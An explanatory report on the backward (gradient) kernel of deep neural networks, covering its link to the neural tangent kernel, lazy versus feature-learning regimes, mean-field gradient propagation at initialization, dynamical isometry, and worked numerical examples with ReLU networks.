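# Backward gradient kernels in deep networks and their role in feature learning

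## Activations, backpropagated gradients and the two kernels of a layer

A deep neural network passes an input, such as an image, through a series of layers, each made of many simple units, to produce an output. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that connect the units of one layer to those of the next. Gradient descent, the standard method, changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on a set of training examples. The backpropagation algorithm finds that direction by working backward from the output through the layers, computing how strongly the output depends on each unit. For each input, every hidden layer (a layer between input and output) therefore has a vector of activations, computed on the way to the output, and a vector of gradients, computed by backpropagation.

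A kernel is a function that assigns a number to each pair of inputs, usually a measure of their similarity. The inner products of a layer's activation vectors form its feature kernel, and the inner products of its gradient vectors form its backward kernel. Two inputs have a large entry in the backward kernel when the output depends on the layer's units in similar ways for both. From 2016, theorists studied this kernel as a fixed property of random, untrained networks. Later work treats it as changing during training and helping to determine which features a network learns. The forward and backward passes share the same weights, but the mathematics is far simpler if those weights are treated as unrelated, and much of the theory concerns when this is justified.

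### Two passes through one set of weights

The notation below is that of Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*. The network is fully connected: each unit receives a signal from every unit in the layer below. It has L hidden layers (its depth; some authors count the L + 1 sets of weights instead) with N units each (its width). For an input x, a list of D numbers, the forward pass computes

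h¹ = W⁰x/√D,  hˡ⁺¹ = Wˡφ(hˡ)/√N,  f = wᵀφ(hᴸ)/(γ√N).

The vector hˡ holds the pre-activations of layer l, the inputs to its units. Applying the activation function φ to each entry gives the activations φ(hˡ). A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The readout weights w combine the top layer's activations into a single output f, and the constant γ sets the output's scale.

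Before training, every weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A sum of N such terms has a typical size of √N, so the division by √N keeps pre-activations at order one at any width. Many programs instead omit this division and draw the weights with variance 1/N. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, point out that both conventions can represent the same functions but give different derivatives with respect to the weights, so a given learning rate has a different effect in each.

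The backward pass is the chain rule. A small rise in one pre-activation changes that unit's activation by φ′(h) times as much, and the activation then feeds every unit of the layer above through one column of Wˡ. In a wide network the resulting derivatives of f are tiny, since each unit supplies only a small share of the output. It is convenient to rescale them to order one by defining the backpropagated gradient as gˡ = γ√N ∂f/∂hˡ. At the top hidden layer this gives gᴸ = φ′(hᴸ)·w, where the dot multiplies unit by unit. Each lower layer follows in two steps:

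zˡ = (Wˡ)ᵀgˡ⁺¹/√N,  then  gˡ = φ′(hˡ)·zˡ.

The vector z is the pre-gradient, the signal that arrives from the layer above before it is multiplied by φ′, the derivative of the layer's activation function. With ReLU, φ′ is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, so an inactive unit has zero gradient whatever its pre-gradient.

The forward pass uses the matrix Wˡ, and the backward pass uses its transpose. The gradient independence assumption replaces Wˡ in the backward pass with a new random matrix that is independent of it. Bordelon and Pehlevan find this assumption accurate near initialization and wherever features barely change, but increasingly inaccurate outside these cases.

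### The two kernels, computed by hand

For two inputs x and x′, the feature kernel Φ and the backward kernel G of layer l are

Φˡ(x, x′) = φ(hˡ(x))ᵀφ(hˡ(x′))/N,  Gˡ(x, x′) = gˡ(x)ᵀgˡ(x′)/N.

Suppose a network has one hidden layer of two ReLU units, with readout weights (1, −2). The pre-activations are (1, 2) for the first input and (3, −1) for the second.

| | h | φ(h) | φ′(h) | g = φ′(h)·w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
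| Input 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, −2) |
| Input 2 | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The feature kernel between the two inputs is Φ₁₂ = (1×3 + 2×0)/2 = 1.5, and the backward kernel is G₁₂ = (1×1 + (−2)×0)/2 = 0.5. Changing the readout weights to (−2, 1) leaves the activations and Φ₁₂ unchanged, but the gradients become (−2, 1) and (−2, 0), and G₁₂ rises to 2. G depends on the weights above the layer and, through φ′(h), on those below, whereas Φ depends only on those below.

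In the top hidden layer, the pre-gradient z equals the readout weight vector w for every input. With ReLU units, G in this layer is the sum of the squared readout weights of the units active on both inputs, divided by N, so it cannot be negative. In lower layers, z varies with the input and G can be positive or negative.

Bordelon and Pehlevan call G the gradient kernel. Lou, Mingard and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, call it both the "backward kernel" and the "backward tangent features kernel", and pair it with a "forward features kernel". This report uses "backward kernel" from here on.

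### The neural tangent kernel as a sum over layers

The two kernels belong together because every weight sits between two layers. The weight from unit j of layer l to unit i of layer l + 1 affects the output only through the pre-activation of unit i, and in proportion to the activation of unit j. Its derivative is therefore

∂f/∂Wˡᵢⱼ = gˡ⁺¹ᵢ φ(hˡⱼ)/(γN).

The N × N matrix of these derivatives is the outer product of g and φ(h). Each entry is one entry of g times one entry of φ(h), so these two vectors determine the whole matrix.

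Suppose that gradient descent takes a small step on a training input x′. Every weight moves in proportion to its derivative at x′. The effect on the output at another input x is that movement times the derivative at x, summed over all the weights. For the matrix Wˡ, the sum over i and j splits into a sum over i that contains only gradients and a sum over j that contains only activations. The result is Gˡ⁺¹(x, x′)Φˡ(x, x′)/γ². Adding up all the sets of weights, and leaving the factor 1/γ² aside for a moment, gives the neural tangent kernel, or NTK:

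K(x, x′) = Σₗ Gˡ⁺¹(x, x′) Φˡ(x, x′),  l = 0, …, L.

At the two ends, Φ⁰ is the inner product of the inputs themselves divided by D, and Gᴸ⁺¹ is 1. Jacot and colleagues introduced the NTK in 2018. It governs how the output changes under training in very small steps:

df(x)/dt = (η/γ²) Σ K(x, x′)Δ(x′),

where the sum runs over the training inputs, η is the learning rate and Δ(x′) is the error signal, which for the usual squared loss is the target minus the current output. Bordelon and Pehlevan set η = γ². The two factors cancel, and the output starts to learn at the same speed whatever the value of γ. Papers that define the NTK simply as the inner product of the derivatives of f keep the 1/γ² inside the kernel.

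As Lou and colleagues explain, each term of the sum is the NTK that the network would have if only that layer's weights could change. Because each term is a product, updating the layer's weights on one input affects the network's output on another only if both factors are nonzero. The two inputs must therefore have overlapping activations below the weights and overlapping gradients above them.

If Φ⁰₁₂ = 0.5 in the two-unit example with the original readout weights, the readout weights contribute 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 to K₁₂ and the first-layer weights contribute 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so K₁₂ = 1.75.

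### How gradients become features

The same outer product shows what training does to the hidden layers. With the learning rate γ², the matrix Wˡ changes at the rate

dWˡ/dt = (γ/N) Σ Δ(x′) gˡ⁺¹(x′) φ(hˡ(x′))ᵀ.

To find the effect on the pre-activations at an input x, apply this change to φ(hˡ(x)) and divide by √N. The activations of x′ and x meet in an inner product, which is N times the feature kernel. Writing γ₀ for γ/√N, the change in Wˡ moves the pre-activations of the layer above at the rate

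γ₀ Σ Δ(x′) Φˡ(x, x′) gˡ⁺¹(x′).

After some training, a layer's pre-activations for an input x are their original random values plus a weighted sum of the training inputs' gradient vectors from earlier steps, plus a further change because the activations below have also changed. A training input x′ contributes more if the network's error on it is large and if the layer below represents it similarly to x. In this sense, gradients become features, and the geometry of the gradients, which G measures, influences the geometry of the activations.

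The reverse also holds. The transposed change in Wˡ acts on the backward pass, and the pre-gradients of layer l move at the rate

γ₀ Σ Δ(x′) Gˡ⁺¹(x, x′) φ(hˡ(x′)).

A layer's activations at earlier training steps contribute to its gradients at later steps, weighted by the backward kernel of the layer above. The full training equations build on these two sums and describe both effects over time.

Such changes matter in a wide network even though a single weight of order one moves by only about γ₀/√N. The N initial weights feeding a unit are random, so their contributions largely cancel, while the N small changes are aligned with the activation vectors of the training inputs, so their contributions add up. The two totals are therefore of the same order.

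We can check the NTK's prediction on the two-unit network. Let γ₀ = 1, let the error be 1 on input 1 and 0 on input 2, and take a step of length 0.1. The pre-activations of input 2 change by 0.1 × 0.5 × (1, −2), from (3, −1) to (3.05, −1.1). The readout weights change by 0.1 times the activations of input 1, from (1, −2) to (1.1, −1.8). The output on input 2 therefore rises from 1 × 3/2 = 1.5 to 1.1 × 3.05/2 = 1.6775. This is a rise of 0.1775, while the NTK predicts 0.1 × 1.75 = 0.175. The difference of 0.0025 comes from the readout weight and the feature changing together, which a kernel held fixed during the step leaves out.

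Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, carry out this one-step calculation for networks without an activation function. In the limit of infinite width, every layer's feature kernel gains a single new component, which is aligned with the training targets and is larger in higher layers.

### Lazy training and feature learning

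The number γ₀ multiplies both of the sums above but does not appear in the equation for the output. It therefore sets how far the hidden layers move while the output learns a given amount. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, put this in terms of initial speeds: the output changes at a rate of order one and the pre-activations at a rate of order γ₀. (They write the output with a factor 1/(γN), so the γ of that paper is γ₀ here.)

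If γ stays fixed while the width grows, γ₀ shrinks towards zero. Jacot and colleagues studied this setting and proved that in the infinite-width limit the NTK stays constant throughout training. Each unit's activation changes by an amount that vanishes with width, but there are so many units that their combined effect on the output does not vanish, so the network still learns. Training then amounts to a classical kernel method, with features fixed by the random initial weights.

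Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called this regime "lazy" and attributed it to the scale of the model's output, which large width is only one way to change. If the output starts at zero and is multiplied by a factor α, the weights move by an amount of order 1/α over a fixed training time, and for large α the model behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights. Almost any smooth model can become lazy this way. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, repeated one of the experiments with 200 ReLU units trained to imitate a network of three. The units' weights grew and clustered around the three target directions with an output factor of 0.1, but barely moved with a factor of 30, though the loss still fell.

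Feature learning persists at infinite width if γ₀ stays fixed, so that γ grows like √N and the output formula divides by N instead of √N. Researchers disagree about what else should count as feature learning, but Simon and colleagues report agreement that, at a minimum, the hidden activations for a given input must change from their initial values. With γ₀ fixed, both Φ and G change during training, and the NTK changes with them.

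Increasing γ₀ moves a network gradually from the lazy regime to the rich one. Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) varied it from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ on several kinds of image-recognition network in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*. They call values far below 1 lazy, values near 1 rich and values far above 1 ultra-rich. Given enough training on fresh data, networks with large γ₀ usually matched or beat those with γ₀ = 1, though at very large values the loss hardly fell for a long initial period. In *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), a study of networks trained on changing data, features barely changed below a critical value of γ₀ and changed sharply more above it. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, caution that whether a sharp transition exists depends on the model.

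Chizat and colleagues found that standard convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, performed worse the lazier their training was. They concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of deep learning on hard tasks.

Before the first training step, γ₀ does not affect either kernel, because the factor γ√N in the definition of g cancels the one in the output. At that point, Φ and G depend only on the inputs, the activation function and the random weights.

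## How gradient size changes from layer to layer at initialization, 2016 to 2018

The diagonal entry G(x, x) of the backward kernel is the average squared gradient of a layer's units for a single input x. Backpropagation multiplies it by some factor at every layer, so even a factor close to 1 can have a large effect in a deep network. If the factor is below 1, the gradients vanish toward the lower layers, which hardly learn. If it is above 1, the gradients explode, and a learning rate that suits the upper layers is far too large for the lower ones.

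The calculation of how much the squared gradient changes at each layer predates the theory of kernels. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, did it for units that respond almost linearly. The usual initialization at the time drew weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of units in the layer below. These weights have variance 1/(3n), which cuts the average squared gradient to a third at every layer. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, extended the calculation to ReLU. About half of the ReLU units are inactive for any input, which reduces the squared gradient by a further factor of two, and a weight variance of 2/n compensates for this. A 30-layer image-recognition network learned with that variance but stalled completely with a variance of 1/n. A 22-layer network learned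 with either.

### The mean field picture

Mean field theory, a method from physics that replaces many interacting units by their average effect, extended these calculations to other activation functions. It also tied the size of the gradients to the fate of the inputs on their way forward. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, set up the forward half. Let the weights have variance σ_w² instead of 1, let layer l have Nₗ units, and add to each unit a bias, a random constant with variance σ_b²:

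hˡ⁺¹ = Wˡφ(hˡ)/√Nₗ + bˡ.

Each pre-activation is a sum of very many independent terms. In a wide layer the pre-activations therefore follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0, and a single number, their variance q, describes them. It changes from layer to layer by the rule

qˡ⁺¹ = σ_w² E[φ(h)²] + σ_b²,

where E is the average over a Gaussian h with variance qˡ. With tanh, a smooth activation function that squashes its input to between −1 and 1, q settles at a value q* that depends on σ_w² and σ_b² but not on the input. Poole and colleagues found that this often takes only about four layers, and their simulated networks with 1,000 units per layer followed the rule closely.

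In a very wide layer, the average over the units of one network approaches the average over random draws of the weights. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) criticizes the earlier variance calculations because a variance over draws need not describe any single network, but this objection applies only to the random fluctuations that remain at finite width.

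Poole and colleagues then followed two nearly identical inputs. The activation function multiplies the small difference between their pre-activations by φ′(h), unit by unit, and the random weights mix the result. On average, the squared length of the difference changes at each layer by the factor

χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(h)²],

where h now has the settled variance q*. If χ₁ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase: nearby inputs draw together, and after enough layers the network can no longer tell them apart. If χ₁ is above 1, it is in the chaotic phase, in which nearby inputs drift apart. The boundary χ₁ = 1 is the critical line, or edge of chaos.

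### The backward recursion and its assumption

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, showed that the same number governs gradients. With δ for the gradient before rescaling, the backward pass for unit i of layer l is

δˡᵢ = φ′(hˡᵢ) Σⱼ Wˡⱼᵢ δˡ⁺¹ⱼ/√Nₗ,

where the sum runs over the units of the layer above. Squaring the right-hand side produces φ′(hˡᵢ)²/Nₗ times a double sum of terms WⱼᵢWₖᵢδⱼδₖ. To average this, Schoenholz and colleagues make the gradient independence assumption. The average of each term then splits into an average over weights times an average over gradients. Two different weights average to zero, so only the terms with j = k survive. There are Nₗ₊₁ of them, each contributing σ_w² E[(δˡ⁺¹)²], and the factor φ′² averages separately. The result is

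E[(δˡ)²] = E[(δˡ⁺¹)²] × (Nₗ₊₁/Nₗ) × χ₁.

In a real network the averages do not separate exactly, because δˡ⁺¹ contains φ′(hˡ⁺¹), and the forward pass computed hˡ⁺¹ with the same matrix Wˡ that now multiplies δˡ⁺¹. Schoenholz and colleagues presented the independence of the two passes as an additional approximation and did not prove it. A year earlier, Kaiming He and colleagues had similarly assumed that the weights are independent of the gradients they multiply. According to Lou and colleagues, the approximation was widely used before anyone proved that it gives the exact gradient covariance at infinite width.

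The recursion describes only the variance. Unlike pre-activations, gradients are typically not Gaussian, even in very wide layers. With ReLU, for instance, about half of them are exactly zero.

The width ratio arises because the two passes sum over different layers. The factor 1/√Nₗ suits the forward sum, which has Nₗ terms, but the backward sum has Nₗ₊₁. If the layer above has half as many units, each unit here receives half as many contributions, and its average squared gradient halves. Glorot and Bengio noted that no single weight variance can satisfy both passes when widths differ, and proposed the compromise 2/(n + n′), where n and n′ are the widths of the layers below and above the weights. He and colleagues showed that the mismatch does not build up: when the ratios of successive layers multiply, the intermediate widths cancel and only the first and last remain. At constant width every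 ratio is 1. With the scaled gradient g the recursion then becomes

Gˡ(x, x) = χ₁ Gˡ⁺¹(x, x).

After k layers, G(x, x) has changed by a factor of χ₁ᵏ. Over 50 layers, χ₁ = 0.9 shrinks it to about 0.005 of its value, and χ₁ = 1.1 multiplies it by about 117. An equivalent description uses the depth scale

ξ = −1/log χ₁,

with the natural logarithm. In the ordered phase ξ is positive and equals the number of layers over which the squared gradient falls by a factor of e, about 2.7. For χ₁ = 0.9 this is 9.5 layers. In the chaotic phase ξ is negative, and the squared gradient grows by the same factor every |ξ| layers, or 10.5 layers for χ₁ = 1.1. On the critical line ξ is infinite and the gradients keep their size at any depth.

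The forward and backward passes share a factor because both depend on how much a small change in a lower layer affects the layers above it. Those layers shrink the change in the ordered phase and amplify it in the chaotic phase, so the derivative is small in the first case and large in the second.

### χ₁ for linear, ReLU and tanh units

For a linear network φ′ is always 1, so χ₁ = σ_w² and the critical weight variance is 1.

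For ReLU, half of the units are active, so χ₁ = σ_w²/2 for any q. The critical value of σ_w² is therefore 2, which agrees with the weight variance of 2/n from He and colleagues. The biases must also be zero, because at σ_w² = 2 the forward rule becomes qˡ⁺¹ = qˡ + σ_b², so q stays at the value set by the input if σ_b² = 0 and otherwise grows with every layer. Schoenholz and colleagues excluded ReLU networks from their general theory because q does not always settle in them.

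For tanh, φ′ is 1 at zero and falls towards 0 for large positive or negative pre-activations, where the unit saturates. A larger settled variance q* saturates more units, so σ_w² must be larger to keep χ₁ = 1. When q* is small, E[φ′(h)²] is roughly 1 − 2q*. At q* = 0.025 this is 0.95, which puts the critical weight variance at about 1.05. Since q* itself depends on both σ_w² and σ_b², tanh networks have a curve of critical settings, all with χ₁ = 1. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, used two points on this curve. The first has σ_w² = 1.05 and σ_b² = 0.00002, and its units are almost linear. The second has σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0.104, and many of its units saturate.

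### Measured gradients and trainable depth

Schoenholz and colleagues tested the recursion on random tanh networks with 240 layers of 300 units. They fed in MNIST images of handwritten digits and measured the squared gradient of the loss with respect to each layer's weights, for values of σ_w² from 1 to 4. As predicted, the gradients shrank or grew exponentially over many orders of magnitude, and the depth scales fitted to these curves agreed well with −1/log χ₁. The agreement was weaker near the critical line, mainly because the networks had finite width. These networks used the same weights in the forward and backward passes, so the result supports the independence assumption for single inputs.

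Huang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Mean field theory for deep dropout networks*, calculated what the assumption leaves out in one case. They took a linear network with a squared loss and targets of zero, and kept the shared weights throughout. The average squared weight gradient in layer l turned out to be the value under independence times

1 + σ_w² + σ_w⁴ + … + σ_w²⁽ᴸ⁻ˡ⁾.

With σ_w² = 0.5, this sum approaches 2 within a few layers. Sharing the weights doubles the gradients, but below those layers they still shrink by the factor χ₁ per layer. At the critical value σ_w² = 1, the sum equals L − l + 1, so it grows with depth. The network in this calculation has as many outputs as hidden units, and its error is proportional to its output. The backward pass therefore starts from a vector that the forward weights have already stretched along the directions they amplify most, and the transposed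 weights stretch it along those directions again.

To test whether the theory also predicts which networks can learn, Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. They varied σ_w² between 1 and 4 and fixed σ_b² at 0.05. They hypothesized that a network can learn only if differences between inputs survive the forward pass and gradient information survives the backward pass. Their measure was the depth scale ξ_c, the number of layers over which the correlation between two inputs moves most of the way to its final value. ξ_c equals −1/log χ₁ in the ordered phase but not in the chaotic phase.

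Networks learned when they were shallower than about 6ξ_c, which is about 57 layers for χ₁ = 0.9 in the ordered phase. At this depth the signal has shrunk by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. Schoenholz and colleagues had no explanation for the number 6. The limit did not visibly depend on the dataset, the length of training or the optimizer. One of the optimizers was RMSProp, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient and so might be expected to compensate for small gradients. Because the limit did not visibly change with RMSProp, the result suggests that lost information also limits depth.

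Dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step, offered a way to separate the two explanations. If a fraction ρ of the units stays on and their activations are scaled up by 1/ρ, the effect on a single input is the same as raising the weight variance to σ_w²/ρ. A suitable σ_w² therefore still keeps the gradient size stable at any depth. But two copies of the same input pass through different random selections of units and come out different, so no setting makes ξ_c infinite. Schoenholz and colleagues found that switching off 1% of the units limited trainable depth to about 100 layers, and that ξ_c predicted the trainable region well.

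Huang and colleagues repeated these experiments with depths up to 250 and found a different rule. Without dropout, 12|1/log χ₁| matched the trainable depth, whereas 6ξ_c was too low and 12ξ_c too high for large weight variances. With dropout, the limit was 12 times the smaller of |1/log χ₁| and ξ_c. By this account, gradient size and the correlation between inputs each limit trainable depth. Huang and colleagues also found that under dropout with shared weights, the recursion for a single input held but the one for pairs of inputs failed. The depth scales come from theory, but the multiples 6 and 12 are empirical fits.

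### Why the right average size is not enough

A network on the critical line preserves the squared length of a gradient on average, but individual gradient vectors can still grow or shrink enormously. How much they do depends on the singular values of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the top layer with respect to the input. These are the factors by which the Jacobian stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, and the transposed matrix, which carries gradients backward, has the same singular values. Their average square is χ₁ᴸ, which equals 1 on the critical line. Pennington and colleagues sought a stronger condition, called dynamical isometry, in which every singular value is close to 1. Backpropagation then approximately preserves the lengths of all gradient vectors and the angles between them.

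Whether a network can have this property depends on the activation function and on how one draws the weights. Besides independent Gaussian weights, Pennington and colleagues considered random orthogonal matrices, which preserve all lengths and angles up to a common factor σ_w. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018), in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*, derived a general formula for the variance of the squared singular values at χ₁ = 1. For orthogonal weights it is

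L × (E[φ′(h)⁴]/E[φ′(h)²]² − 1),

and Gaussian weights add a further L. The term in brackets measures how unevenly the slope φ′ varies among units. The table gives the result for three activation functions. Hard tanh equals its input between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range, and p is the fraction of units inside it.

| Activation function | Orthogonal weights | Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|
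| Linear | 0 | L |
| ReLU | L | 2L |
| Hard tanh | L(1/p − 1) | L/p |

With Gaussian weights, the variance of the squared singular values grows at least in proportion to depth, whatever the activation function. In a critical ReLU network of 200 layers, the largest squared singular value is about 1,090, so the network stretches one direction 33-fold. Because the average squared singular value is 1, many other directions must shrink to almost nothing. Orthogonal weights can keep this variance small for hard tanh and similar functions, but not for ReLU, because half of its units have zero slope at any setting. For hard tanh, moving along the critical line towards small q* brings p close to 1, and at p = 0.995 the variance for 200 layers is about 1. The drawback is that nearly all units then behave linearly at initialization.

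Pennington and colleagues tested the effect on learning speed in 2017, using networks with 200 layers of 400 units on CIFAR-10. They compared the two critical tanh settings given earlier with a ReLU network at σ_w² = 2. They tuned the learning rate separately for each of four optimizers and averaged the results over 30 random initializations. The almost linear tanh network with orthogonal weights learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks. Orthogonal weights made a large difference at σ_w² = 1.05 but little at σ_w² = 2, as the theory predicts. Since χ₁ was 1 in every case, the average gradient size cannot explain these differences.

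Networks that started with a small but nonzero q*, rather than perfect isometry, learned fastest, reached the highest test accuracy and kept their singular values close together for longer during training. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) describes how a few singular directions often come to dominate a deep network's Jacobian, and follows their separation during training in a simplified ten-layer model.

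Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, extended both conditions to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image. They again assumed independent backward weights and found the same factor χ₁ and critical line. They then trained two 4,000-layer tanh networks with identical weight variance on MNIST. The network with Gaussian weights was still below 60% accuracy after 90,000 steps, while the one with orthogonal filters reached 95% test accuracy after 10,000.

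Orthogonal filters alone did not give good results on new images at extreme depth. Each filter averages over neighboring positions, and thousands of these averages blur the image's spatial pattern. Xiao and colleagues therefore put all the initial weight at the center of each filter, so that each position at first passes its signal only to the same position in the next layer. With this initialization, they trained networks of 10,000 layers without residual connections, which carry a layer's input around it, or batch normalization, which rescales activations during training. Test accuracy was 99% on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10, and the number of passes through the data needed for training did not increase with depth.

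The networks' test accuracy stopped improving with depth somewhere between tens and hundreds of layers. Xiao and colleagues concluded that residual connections and batch normalization probably improve what a network can learn as well as making it easier to train.

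## Gradient similarity between inputs and the neural tangent kernel, 2018 to 2020

The factor χ₁ describes how the gradient for a single input grows or shrinks as it passes backward through a network. The entries of G for two different inputs help determine how much a training step on one input changes the output on the other. Between 2018 and 2020, theorists used these entries to compute the NTK of infinitely wide random networks exactly. They also proved that the gradient independence assumption gives the correct result under a simple condition on the readout weights.

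### The recursion for a pair of inputs

Each backpropagated gradient is φ′(h) times the pre-gradient z, so the backward kernel of layer l is

Gˡ(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ φ′(hˡᵢ(x)) φ′(hˡᵢ(x′)) zˡᵢ(x) zˡᵢ(x′).

The two pre-gradients come from the layer above through the same weights:

zˡᵢ(x) zˡᵢ(x′) = (1/N) Σⱼ Σₖ Wˡⱼᵢ Wˡₖᵢ gˡ⁺¹ⱼ(x) gˡ⁺¹ₖ(x′).

As in the calculation for a single input, the gradient independence assumption leaves only the terms with j = k, and the right-hand side averages to σ_w²Gˡ⁺¹(x, x′) for every unit i. The assumption also makes z independent of h, so in a wide layer the average over units splits into two factors:

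Gˡ(x, x′) = Φ̇ˡ(x, x′) Gˡ⁺¹(x, x′),  Φ̇ˡ(x, x′) = σ_w² E[φ′(hˡ(x)) φ′(hˡ(x′))].

Φ̇ is the derivative kernel. When x = x′, it equals χ₁ once the variance of the pre-activations has settled. The recursion computes G for each pair of inputs using only that pair's pre-activations and its entry of G in the layer above.

At the top hidden layer, the pre-gradient is the readout vector w for both inputs. If the readout weights also have variance σ_w², then Gᴸ = Φ̇ᴸ, and repeating the step gives

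Gˡ = Φ̇ˡ Φ̇ˡ⁺¹ ⋯ Φ̇ᴸ.

All of these factors come from the forward pass. A unit's pre-activations for two inputs are jointly Gaussian, with covariance σ_w²Φˡ(x, x′) + σ_b² in layer l + 1. One pass up through the layers therefore gives every Φ and Φ̇, and multiplying the Φ̇ together from the top down gives every G without backpropagation.

For two inputs whose pre-activations have the same variance, the average product of their slopes cannot exceed the average squared slope in magnitude. On the critical line, Φ̇ therefore lies between −1 and 1, so two gradient vectors cannot become more similar as they propagate back toward the input.

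### The NTK as a sum of products

Inserting the product into the NTK, K = Σ Gˡ⁺¹Φˡ, gives

K(x, x′) = Σₗ Φˡ Φ̇ˡ⁺¹ ⋯ Φ̇ᴸ,  l = 0, …, L,

where the last term is simply Φᴸ. Jacot and colleagues obtained the same kernel by adding one layer at a time. If K⁽ᴸ⁾ is the NTK of a network with L hidden layers, then

K⁽ᴸ⁾ = Φ̇ᴸ K⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ + Φᴸ.

The term Φᴸ represents learning by the readout weights. The other term represents learning by all the weights below them, scaled by the new layer's derivative kernel.

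Their proof lets the layers become infinitely wide one after another, starting from the bottom. Lou and colleagues write that this derivation implicitly used gradient independence. *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (Yang, 2019) says that it did not, correcting a statement in its own earlier version. When the top layer is added, the NTK of the layers below has already converged to a fixed value, and the only weights that multiply the slopes φ′(hᴸ) are the new readout weights, which were not used to compute hᴸ. However, real networks have layers of similar width, and Yang notes that the order of the limits can change the result if the readout is not random.

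In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) wrote out the sum of products and proved a result for finite ReLU networks. If each of the L hidden layers has width at least of order L⁶ log(L/δ)/ε⁴, then with probability 1 − δ the NTK of the random network is within (L + 1)ε of its limit, for inputs of length at most 1. For three hidden layers and ε = 0.1, L⁶/ε⁴ is about seven million, so the guarantee is of little use for networks of ordinary size.

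Arora and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide ReLU network, trained to the end on a squared loss, makes nearly the same predictions as kernel regression with the NTK. The prediction for a new input x is

f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y,

where X stands for the training inputs and y for their targets. To find out how well such a network performs, one can therefore compute the kernel and skip the training.

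"On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net" (2019) computed the NTK exactly for convolutional networks and tested it on CIFAR-10. The NTK of an 11-layer network reached 77% accuracy, 10 percentage points more than the best earlier result for a fixed kernel derived from a random network. The earlier kernels describe networks in which only the top layer learns, so they contain Φᴸ but none of the terms with a derivative kernel. Those terms may account for some of the gain, but some may also come from pooling, an averaging over image positions that researchers had thought would take too much computation to do exactly on a dataset of this size. The corresponding finite network, trained without batch normalization and similar aids, was about 6 points more accurate than its NTK.

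### A ReLU network with three hidden layers

For ReLU, both Φ and Φ̇ have closed formulas. Cho and Saul (2011), in *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification*, studied them as kernels in their own right. Let θ be the angle between a layer's pre-activation vectors for two inputs, so that their correlation is ρ = cos θ. With a weight variance of 2 and no biases,

Φ̇ = 1 − θ/π,  ρ(next layer) = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π.

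The first formula follows from simple geometry. The product of the two slopes is 1 if the unit is active on both inputs and 0 otherwise. A unit is active on an input when its weight vector points within 90° of that input's activation vector in the layer below. The directions within 90° of both vectors span an angle of π − θ out of 2π, and multiplying this fraction by the weight variance of 2 gives 1 − θ/π. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) notes that the formula for Φ̇ is much easier to derive than the one for Φ, because the product of slopes is constant in each quadrant of the plane of pre-activation pairs.

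As an example, consider a network with three hidden layers and a variance of 2 for all weights, including the readout. If two inputs have first-layer pre-activations with correlation 0.5, the angle between them is 60°, or π/3, so Φ̇¹ = 1 − 1/3 = 0.667. The correlation in the second layer is (0.866 + 2.094 × 0.5)/3.142 = 0.609, which corresponds to an angle of 52.5° and gives Φ̇² = 0.708. The third layer has correlation 0.684, an angle of 46.8° and Φ̇³ = 0.740. Multiplying the derivative kernels from the top down gives the backward kernel.

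| Hidden layer | Pre-activation correlation | Φ̇ | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (top) | 0.684 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| 2 | 0.609 | 0.708 | 0.740 × 0.708 = 0.524 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.524 × 0.667 = 0.349 |

For a single input, Φ̇ and G are both 1 in every layer, so the entries in the last column are the cosines of the angles between the two gradient vectors. These angles widen from 42° in the top layer to 70° in the first, while the angle between the pre-activations narrows from 60° to 47° going up the network.

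In the forward pass, ReLU sets negative values to zero, so any two activation vectors both have a positive average. This shared part makes them more alike at every layer. In the backward pass, each unit keeps or zeroes its pre-gradient z according to the sign of h, which is unrelated to the sign of z, so the gradients keep an average of zero and gain no shared part. Units that are active on only one of the two inputs have a zero in the other input's gradient vector, which makes the two vectors less alike. Each layer on the way down multiplies G by Φ̇, the probability that a unit active on one input is also active on the other.

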